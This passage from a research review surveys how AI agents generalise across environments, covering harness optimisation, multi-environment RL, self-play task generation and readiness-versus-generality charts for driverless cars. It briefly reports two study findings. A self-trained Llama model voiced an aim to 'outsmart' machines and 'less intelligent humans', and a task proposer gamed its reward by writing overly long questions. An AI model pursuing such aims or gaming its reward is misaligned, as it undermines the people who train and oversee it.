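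This protection took little human work for ALFWorld and WebShop, because the examples were the model's own attempts with the failures left in. Only SciWorld needed an expert. But a developer has to know which environments to include, so this kind of SFT is better at preserving known abilities than at preparing an agent for something new.

### Other models sometimes gained

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and found mostly positive transfer. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, separately in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). Scores in the environments a model hadn't trained in rose in 28 of 40 cases. The gains were small, averaging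 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, whereas scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points.

Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was far stronger than transfer to other environments. Training the 7B model on only easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Testing only on WebShop would therefore have made the agent look much more general than it was.

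Transfer depended heavily on the pair of environments. SearchQA training raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both require good search queries. BabyAI training lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which an agent can come to depend on. That can't be the whole explanation, because BabyAI training nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4.

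The two studies found opposite effects of ALFWorld training on WebShop performance. Liu and colleagues' model scored less than half of what it had at the start of RL, while Xi and colleagues' 7B model rose from 28.6 to 34.3. The models came from different families, and Xi and colleagues gave partial credit for imperfect purchases. Liu and colleagues' model had also just learned to use WebShop in 20 steps of training, so it had a newly learned skill that it could lose.

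Forgetting a learned skill isn't inevitable, though. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model thoroughly in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at TextCraft than a model trained only there. Perhaps a half-learned skill is easier to lose than a well-practised one, but neither study set out to test this. Because the results depend so much on the model and its earlier training, the losses are evidence of a weakness in present methods but don't show that forgetting is unavoidable.

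### Changing the program around the model

Developers can also improve an agent by changing its harness, the program that controls the model's input and tools and combines several attempts. The model keeps its existing abilities because its weights don't change, but the harness can still overfit to one benchmark.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, an AI system for improving software. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas, sends separate agents to try them, and records the lessons from each trial. People supply the starting software, the goal and the scoring program, but Arbor chooses the individual experiments. The researchers had it improve a search harness using 50 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. They then tested the improved harness, without further changes, on two other benchmarks: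 HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of hard questions from many subjects, and DeepSearchQA, another search test.

| Benchmark | Original harness (%) | Harness optimised on BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 300 other questions | 45.3 | 67.7 |
| HLE | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | 61.0 ± 6.8 | 69.0 ± 6.4 |

Optimising for one benchmark improved results on the others, though the error ranges for DeepSearchQA overlap. The transfer is also fairly near, since Jin and colleagues ran all three benchmarks as search tasks. The winning design makes several independent searches and compares the evidence for each answer. More searching per question would probably help on most such tests, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching rather than from a better search method.

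An AI system can also overfit a harness to the tasks it practises on. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the coding agent Claude Code raised its score on 36 practice tasks from 58.3 to 75.0, but gained only 1.9 points on the 53 held-out tasks. Arbor scored lower on the practice tasks, at 72.2, but gained 7.6 points on the held-out tasks. Jin and colleagues attribute this larger gain to a rule that accepts a change only if it also improves the held-out score. The rule slightly inflates the held-out score, but it doesn't affect the results on HLE or DeepSearchQA, which Arbor never used.

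Whether a setup transfers seems to depend on the tools the new task needs. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a small controller to choose the workflow, tools, length limits and instructions for each question, while keeping the language model (Qwen2.5-7B) fixed. They then used the controller on a new set of questions without retraining it.

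| Controller trained on | Tested on | No controller (%) | Transferred controller (%) | Controller trained on the test task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.4 | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K | MedQA (medical exams) | 49.1 | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | MedQA | 49.1 | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| HotpotQA | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

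The transferred controller was nearly as good as a specially trained one on DROP, gave about half the specially trained one's benefit on MedQA, and gave no benefit on GAIA. Taparia and colleagues explain that HotpotQA and MedQA both rely on web search, whereas GAIA needs tools for pictures and other media. HotpotQA and GAIA questions are very similar by the paper's measure of meaning, so having similar questions was not enough for transfer. The GAIA result is weak evidence by itself, because the test has only about a hundred questions and the gap between 2 and 6 per cent is about four questions.

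### Training in many environments at once

If training in one environment makes an agent depend on that environment's quirks, training in many should help, because the quirks of one are no use in the others. Developers of larger models have found this. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes replacing separate training stages for different tasks with a single stage covering them all, during which scores rose steadily on a wide range of benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a later model in the series, reports that RL in 21 environments at once gave stable gains, whereas training in only one caused "severe regressions" on other benchmarks.

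Extensive training in one field can also transfer to others. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), RL on more than 100,000 programming tasks improved performance on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. But in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), RL limited to programming and search did not improve scores on three tests of tool use, while RL on a broad set of synthetic agent tasks did.

Adding more training environments has usually continued to improve scores, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. Much of that improvement came before the 500th environment. *EnvFactory* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a larger gain between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85.

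More environments usually bring more tasks, so these results don't show which of the two helps. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a new task changes what the agent has to achieve, while a new environment changes how it interacts, for example through different commands or feedback. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied tasks and environments separately in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They defined loss as −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and found that the part of the loss that depends on a quantity D shrinks in proportion to D^(−α). A larger α means each doubling of D helps more.

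| What the developer doubles | α | Reduction in that part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds (different apps, websites or code repositories) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of a world, with different commands or feedback | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

One programming experiment kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of computation fixed. Replacing 64 variants of one code repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0 to 26.1 per cent. With few environments, adding tasks helped very little. Tripuraneni and colleagues' diversity measure would predict this.

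But an agent can also train in too many environments for its training budget. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments in which agents choose actions based on pictures. A single model trained on a mixture of environments scored 43.2 on average, compared with 48.4 for separate models trained on one environment each. When text descriptions of the same scenes replaced the pictures, mixing lowered the average only from 70.4 to 69.5, so the drop came largely from learning to interpret the pictures rather than from incompatible rules.

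They then chose 30 of the 200 environments so that the set required all 72 abilities they had identified. Their method avoided near-duplicates and pairs that pushed the model's weights in opposite directions. Every training run used the same amount of computation. The scores below are for Qwen3-VL-8B in environments it had not trained on.

| Training | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
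| None | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 environments | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random environments, spread across categories | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen environments | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 chosen environments, with text hints that training gradually removes | 26.5 | 20.7 |

Training on 30 well-chosen environments worked better than training on all 200. But the total computation was the same, so each of the 200 got only about a sixth as much training as each of the 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have had enough. This trade-off comes from the fixed training budget, and a longer run might remove it. Hints early in training, which are a form of extra supervision, also improved performance on unfamiliar tasks where the agent had no hints.

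Breadth therefore seems to reduce the losses that Liu and colleagues found, but it costs money. He and colleagues put the cost of an artificial environment at about $4, compared with 18 cents for an artificial task. They estimate that new environments are the best use of money if each costs less than about $40, and that a real code repository with working tests probably costs more. Each environment needs its own rules, tasks and verifier, so a developer who wants hundreds of them has to find a cheaper source than human engineers.

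## Models that generate their own training tasks

Developers would need fewer engineers to build training environments if a model could write its own tasks. Several research groups have tried this form of self-play. If it worked indefinitely and the skills carried over to other tasks, developers could increase both training autonomy and generality by adding computing power alone.

### How the loop works

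Most of these systems have a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that scores the attempts. The proposer and solver usually start from the same pretrained model. RL trains both, rewarding the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, because a solver trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always or never gets right.

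Suppose the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that practises on code, gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, or zero if p is exactly 0 or 1. R-Zero, another 2025 system that many later studies build on, gives 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875 in Absolute Zero but only 0.25, before any penalty, in R-Zero, where the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

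The methods differ more in how they check answers. Absolute Zero runs programs to find the right answers. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as the right one, so its p is only the share of attempts that give that answer. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards it.

### Self-made coding tasks and maths

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built every task from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to supply whichever of the three is missing:

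- the output, by tracing the program
- an input that would produce the given output
- the program, given a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs

To propose a task of the first two kinds, the model writes a program and an input after being shown a few of its earlier tasks and asked for something different. Software runs the program twice and rejects the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key, which is therefore always correct. When the solver must write the program, the software tests it on input-output pairs the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists memorised cases fails. People supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the loop could have started without it.

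They then tested the models on ordinary coding and maths problems. All the models below have about 7 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on 8,500 curated maths problems | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 |
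| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | RL on 22,000 curated coding tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 |

Practice on self-made coding tasks raised the ordinary model's maths score by 10.9 points, about as much as RL on 8,500 maths problems did, and the coding model's by 15.2. Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with an average maths gain of 0.65 points for six models trained with RL on curated coding tasks. The contrast is a little unfair, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in maths and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2. Some of these gains may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, as with other RL on this family of models.

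Absolute Zero compares less well with models that had ordinary human supervision. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested the version trained from Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems that involve tables. It scored 68.8, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 91.9. On logic puzzles, Absolute Zero scored 5.1 and the instruction-tuned version scored 18.1. The two models had very different training, so these gaps in performance are only weak evidence about self-play as a method.

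Training on varied types of task improved maths scores more than training the model to propose tasks. The ordinary model scored 38.4 in maths with the full method, but 32.0 when it trained only on output-tracing tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained it to solve tasks but not to propose them, it scored 36.0.

The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker at maths, improved only from 3.4 to 6.8, slightly less than with RL on curated problems. It also produced some alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the human work of choosing tasks but still needs safety oversight.

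### Starting from random weights

Absolute Zero starts from a model pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of its training. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the pretraining on human writing as well. They started with two small networks, a generator and a learner, with random weights.

The generator writes programs for a universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. The minimal programming language has instructions for moving along a tape of numbers, changing the numbers, repeating steps and printing bytes. Every string of instructions is a valid program. The learner sees only the printed bytes and learns to predict each one from those before it. Training compares each prediction with the actual next byte, so nobody has to judge the answers.

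Deciding which programs to reward is harder. Difficulty alone is a bad guide, because random bytes are as hard as possible to predict and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program with output y by

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights halfway through the training so far. ∇L(y) measures how the loss on y would respond to a small change in each weight, and P rescales each weight's change as the training algorithm does. The product roughly estimates how much the loss on y would change if the learner undid its recent learning. It is close to zero for output the learner has already mastered, and it should also be small for noise, which is mostly unrelated to what the learner has learned. It is large for output that extends what the learner has recently been learning. The researchers chose this reward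 after trying several others at small scale.

They then measured how well the learner predicted real data it had never trained on. Its zero-shot loss on text, images, music and speech fell as computation C increased, following L = E + A/C^α with a separate fit for each kind of data. The exponents α were similar to those other researchers have found when training directly on such data, though DNA was an exception.

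The loss fell far more slowly when programs were sampled at random instead of written by a trained generator. By round 512 the generator had written a program that printed the Fibonacci numbers, which random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to produce on average. Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on text from hand-designed grammars, which build strings out of nested phrases and so draw on people's knowledge of how language is structured. That knowledge helped with language, and these models did better than self-play on text and code. They did worse on images, music and speech, which suggests that self-play learned something more widely useful without it.

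Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that turn up in many kinds of data, such as copying, recursion and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of France. They propose that

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information available to the model and D_u the amount of universal structure. (C is a constant here, not computation.) Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the third term never shrinks.

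As an invented example, suppose a large model's loss is 2.5 bits per byte, with 0.6 from unavoidable noise, 0.9 from missing facts and 1.0 from missing structure. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in self-play cuts the loss from missing structure by a fifth and leaves the rest unchanged. The total then falls to 2.3 with ten times as much self-play and to 2.14 with a hundred times as much, but it can never fall below 1.5.

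The results are consistent with the formula but don't test it. The formula yields the observed curve only if we also assume that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, and nobody has a way to measure D_u and D_c separately. The transfer itself is better established than the formula, and it fits Goldblum and colleagues' reply to the no-free-lunch theorems.

The experiments also used very small models, all with fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than those in the Absolute Zero experiments. The researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings according to the loss on web text and DNA, so real data still influenced the training. They present the method as a possible supplement to training on natural data, not a replacement.

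### Learning from one's own verdicts

A program can't generate an answer key for most tasks that people care about. Qi and colleagues asked how much a model can learn when it must judge its own work. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For instance, if Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is lying and Bob must be a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers.

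The model received puzzles without solutions. It wrote several answers to each and checked every answer several times. For example, with ten checks and a threshold of 0.8, an answer would count as right if it passed at least eight checks, count as wrong if it failed at least eight, and otherwise be discarded. Training then made the answers judged right more likely relative to those judged wrong. In a variant called revision, the model rewrote an answer it had judged wrong, and training favoured the new version if the model judged it right.

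Qi and colleagues ran the same training with the true answers for comparison. The models are from Google's Gemma 3 family, and the scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model and training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| 4B, own verdicts on 2–3 people | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| 4B, true answers on 2–3 people | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
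| 4B, own verdicts on 2–3, then on 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| 4B, own verdicts on 2–3, then true answers on 4–5 people | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 | 53.3 |
| 12B, before training | 77.7 | 51.9 | 24.4 | 47.5 |
| 12B, own verdicts with revision on 2–3 people | 84.8 | 58.7 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| 12B, true answers on 2–3 people | 86.8 | 60.3 | 27.0 | 53.6 |

Using only its own verdicts, the 4B model improved from 31.0 to 44.8, compared with 53.3 when the second stage used true answers. None of the models trained on puzzles with six to eight people. On these harder puzzles, the 4B model's score rose from 10.3 to 20.6 with its own verdicts and to 29.8 with true answers in the second stage. Self-training therefore transferred to harder puzzles, but the gain was only about half as large as with true answers.

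The 12B model did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with true answers, scoring 52.8 against 53.6. This gap is much smaller than the 4B model's 8.5 points, but size is not the only reason, because the 12B model had only one stage of training. After one stage with revision, the 4B model scored 42.2 against 46.6 with true answers, a gap of 4.4 points. On the hardest puzzles, the 12B model did equally well with its own verdicts and with true answers, but neither improved it much. A 1B model judged too unreliably to benefit much, and its score rose from 7.8 to 8.4 at best.

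The training seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right stayed about the same. Gains were smaller when the training prompts were less tidy. After training on 20,000 mixed reasoning prompts, including proofs and science questions, the 4B model improved by 1.6 points on the MATH500 test and 2.9 on problems with tables. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model often could not distinguish a plausible argument from a correct one, but they could not separate this from the effect of using different prompts.

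### Why the gains run out

When a model both writes the questions and judges the answers, training can eventually do harm. Three groups ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and found that its scores peaked early. The peak came in round 2 in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), round 3 in *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and round 4 in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In *Questioning the Questions*, the average maths score after ten rounds was 11.6 points lower than before any self-training.

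Invalid questions are one cause. Li, Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check samples of R-Zero's questions, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's filter lowered the fifth-round share further, to 27.6 per cent. The filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, as a sign of moderate difficulty, but a question with a missing condition also produces scattered answers and so can pass the filter.

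To measure the damage, they trained the model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. It scored 46.5, barely above its score of 46.2 before training. When they replaced the invalid questions with repaired versions, it scored 49.9. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the experiment is good evidence that invalid questions reduce the gains from self-training.

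The questions also become repetitive. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted generated questions into 128 topics. The starting model's questions covered 89 of them, but after R-Zero training they covered only 65. One topic had 951 questions, nearly all of which asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing. Three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of the fifth-round sample that Li, Huang and colleagues examined, and the penalty had treated the most common type as 22 different groups.

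Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found another way the proposer gamed its reward. The variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions had become extremely long. The paper also describes drift, in which a model trained on its own answers reinforces its errors and moves further from the truth.

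Wang and colleagues tried to detect the decline before it starts. After each round, they fitted a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to fall. A developer could use this as a signal to stop. But a positive difference doesn't prove progress, since meaningless text would also be hard to predict. Cowsik and colleagues had the same problem with rewarding difficulty.

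### A little outside data

R-Few, proposed by Yu, Liang and colleagues, adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero. The proposer gets zero to five of these examples each time it generates a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions. The examples come from a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table shows average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

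| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, questions and answers drawn from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human examples, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5 per cent of the human examples (11,600), the 8B model did slightly better than one trained on all of them, though the 4B model remained 3.6 points behind. The variety and length of the questions also stayed stable during training. No model was trained on the same examples without self-play for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the examples alone. Other researchers have raised maths scores considerably with RL on 8,500 problems, so 11,600 is not a tiny number.

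When Yu, Liang and colleagues took the examples from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. Maths examples improved performance across the widest range of subjects, and physics and maths examples each improved performance in the other subject. A developer can use this to control what the model learns, but someone has to decide in advance which subjects matter.

Human examples seem to help partly by widening the range of tasks that models generate. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked models for 1,000 tasks and estimated how many distinct kinds the set contained. Without examples, the two most varied of the four models tested, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. A pool of 175 human-written tasks scored 20.0, and tasks generated by drawing on the whole pool scored 29.1, so the model did more than copy the examples,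 although a larger set has more room for variety. Other ways of using the same pool helped less, and the researchers measured only the variety of the tasks, not whether training on them improved transfer.

Outside help can take the form of a topic map instead of worked examples. Mishra rewarded the proposer for choosing neglected topics, which raised the number of topics covered from 65 to 107. The map came from about 12,500 human-written maths questions, used without their answers. The solver's score on MATH500 rose from 79.6 to 81.0, or about seven more questions correct. When the topic reward was given much less or much more weight, the score fell below R-Zero's.

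Before self-training begins, Li, Huang and colleagues' R-Quest uses GPT-5.6-Sol's judgements to teach the solver to reject invalid questions. It also uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare questions by type of task rather than wording. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the starting model and still improving. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE as taking both questions and reference answers from documents, so the human input is text that people wrote for other purposes.

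### Missing supervision or a missing verifier

All of these systems still depend on people, in different ways. People also designed the rewards in all of them and wrote the prompts in all except Cowsik and colleagues' experiment. The table includes G-Zero (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Starting weights | Verifier | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | Python | Three task formats, one example program |
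| Cowsik and colleagues | Random | The next byte of the program's output | Settings tuned on web text and DNA |
| Qi and colleagues | Pretrained and instruction-tuned | The model itself | Puzzles or prompts without answers |
| R-Zero | Pretrained | Majority vote | None |
| R-Quest | Pretrained | Majority vote | A stronger model's labels for valid and invalid questions |
| Mishra's system | Pretrained | Majority vote | Topic map from human questions |
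| R-Few | Pretrained | Majority vote, human answers | 2,300 to 11,600 human examples |
| G-Zero | Pretrained | None; assumes that hints improve answers | None |
| J-Zero | Pretrained | A judge model that trains alongside the solver | The judge starts as an existing reward model |

Answer checks are a form of supervision, and the autonomy of training depends on whether people have to supply new ones for each task. People had to create Python only once, as with the rules of Go, and Absolute Zero can use it to check any number of new tasks.

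The best evidence that the verifier is the main limit comes from Qi and colleagues, who kept the model and puzzles the same and changed only what judged the answers. The 4B model scored 8.5 points higher with true answers in the second stage than without them. The 12B model, which is a better judge, lost less without them. The repaired questions in the R-Quest study also support this, because a majority vote can't produce a right answer to a question that has none.

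J-Zero extends this to tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. Its judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better: the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, and an answer assembled from smaller subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. With this judge, the 4B model kept improving for ten rounds and averaged 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. With a fixed judge, it stopped improving after about three rounds, at 52.7. Roughly two thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero therefore remained without training the judge, and much of that probably comes from the existing reward model J-Zero started with. The assumptions about which answer is better also did not hold at first. An outside model preferred the assembled answer in only 21 per cent of comparisons in the first round, though this later rose to between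 70 and 80 per cent.

G-Zero tries to train models without a judge. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and training makes the solver favour the answer it gives with the hint. The proposer gets a higher reward when the hint makes the solver's original answer look less likely. A higher reward shows that the hint affected the solver, but not that the hint was correct. Huang and colleagues report that training on open-ended questions also improved maths, by up to 5.2 points on a 2025 competition test. Chu, Jeon and colleagues tested G-Zero on two Qwen3 models and found gains of 0.8 and 1.9 points on the same test.

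However, a reliable verifier is not enough for generality. Absolute Zero's answer keys are always right and R-Zero's are often wrong, yet Absolute Zero scored slightly lower on the nine tests of maths and general reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues took the Absolute Zero scores from another group's report, so the small difference may not be meaningful, but a perfect verifier gave no visible advantage. Python can check only tasks about programs, and some of the tests require knowledge that running a program can't provide.

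The limit therefore depends on what the model is meant to learn. For skills that a program can check, such as logic and coding, a verifier matters more than a large supply of human labels, and people may need to build it only once. To learn a broad range of subjects, the model also needs outside information, though a few thousand varied examples or a collection of documents can replace many labels. The need for a verifier and the need for outside information are both hardest to remove in open-ended work. Yu, Mou and colleagues found that most self-play research still concerns fields with checkable answers, so there is little evidence yet on how well these methods work elsewhere.

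## Driverless cars and robots: working alone in some places or supervised in many

A model trained with little human help may still need someone to watch it work. Such supervision is easiest to see in cars and robots, where a person either is or isn't ready at the controls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's taxis high on autonomy and low on generality, and researchers working for the European Commission have described the same pattern in many other technologies.

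### Readiness and generality

*AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) introduced readiness-versus-generality charts. The vertical axis is the Technology Readiness Level (TRL), a nine-point scale that NASA devised. At TRL 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles, and at TRL 9, a complete system has been shown to work in normal operation. The horizontal axis lists versions of one technology from narrow to general, and each version can do everything the one before it can, and more.

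Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, updated the charts and added new ones. Three of them, with readiness levels after the colons, look like this:

| Technology | Narrow version | Middle version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home cleaning robots | One task, such as vacuuming: 9 | One task with varied objects, such as folding laundry: 3 | Many chores: 1 |
| Transport scheduling | Timetables made in advance: 9 | Timetables revised as delays happen: 9 | Any combination of transport systems: 3 to 7 |
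| Virtual assistants | Set written queries in one field: 9 | Spoken queries in many fields: 7 to 9 | Open-ended conversation that anticipates the user's needs: 1 to 3 |

So people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner in any electrical shop while a robot that did all the housework was still basic research.

To make a chart, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chose the generality levels based on how the technology had developed. For each level, they compared the work of the best team or company as of 2020 with a written list of criteria. Outside specialists then reviewed the ratings, and error bars marked the uncertain ones. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements.

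The charts show that it makes little sense to ask whether a technology is ready without saying how general it has to be. They are much weaker evidence of a trade-off, because their lines can't slope upwards. A robot that does every chore can also vacuum, so a narrow version of a technology is always at least as ready as a general one. How steeply a line falls also depends partly on where the researchers set the levels, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that splitting one level into two or three can flatten the line.

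Comparing charts made at different times is more informative. Nobody had a good open-ended assistant when the 2022 edition came out, but OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. General assistants became far more usable within months, and narrow ones didn't get worse.

Research funding may also explain some of the pattern. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that funding programmes often demand a particular readiness level, which tempts researchers to solve a simplified problem in a carefully chosen field. A product may therefore be narrow because of the funder's requirements rather than the limit of what was possible.

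In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (August 2026) turned the idea into a rule for rating projects automatically. Their classifier rates a project at the level of generality claimed for it. If a company had proved its driverless taxi in one suburb but claimed that the taxi could drive anywhere, the rating would depend on the evidence for driving anywhere, and would usually be lower than if the company had claimed only the suburb.

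One language model agent proposes a readiness level ℓ from the description of the project. Six others each look for one kind of weakness, such as poor data or unclear legal rights to use it, and can impose a cap c. Ordinary code then calculates

ℓ* = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ),

where ρ is 7 for a regulated product without stated certification and 9 otherwise. A final agent can lower the result but not raise it.

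Vasquez and colleagues tried this on ten graduate theses. A single language model using the 2022 European criteria gave an average rating of 6.2, and their panel gave 4.5. The single model put one thesis at level 7 because the thesis's algorithm had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera, even though the model's output noted that one object was little evidence of generality. The panel gave that thesis 5. The lower ratings are plausible for student work, but no experts rated the theses, so nobody knows which method was more accurate. The classifier also assumes a trade-off between readiness and generality, so its results can't be evidence for that trade-off.

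### Driving levels and the operating domain

Car engineers grade automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used those levels as the "generality" axis of their chart for self-driving cars, so the chart actually plots readiness against autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Readiness in the 2022 report |
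|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives | 9 |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, in some conditions | Does the rest | 9 |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, in some conditions | Watches constantly and does the rest | 9 |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in some conditions | Takes over when asked | 5 to 9 |
| 4 | Does all the driving, in some conditions, and can stop safely by itself | Nothing | 4 to 7 |
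| 5 | Does all the driving, in all conditions | Nothing | 2 to 4 |

Engineers call the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself its operational design domain. It can specify types of road, speeds, weather, light, traffic and whether the area is already mapped. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the size of this domain. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider level 5 poorly defined because even a skilled human driver can't cope with every possible condition.

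A single car can be at different levels in different conditions. In one example, a system that keeps a car in its lane is at level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night, and level 2 in rain, fog or snow. Widening the system's domain to include snow would lower the level its maker could claim for the whole domain. The scale therefore builds in a tension between autonomy and generality for any fixed system, but it does not show whether a better system could have more of both.

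The level 4 rating was arguably too low even in 2022. The researchers said they rated the best company, and Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. They mention that service as one of the field's greatest achievements, yet gave 5 as the most common readiness for level 4. By the same criteria, Waymo's city service would surely rate at or near 9 now. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, says in its research summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that level 5 cars still do not exist.

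### Waymo's driverless service

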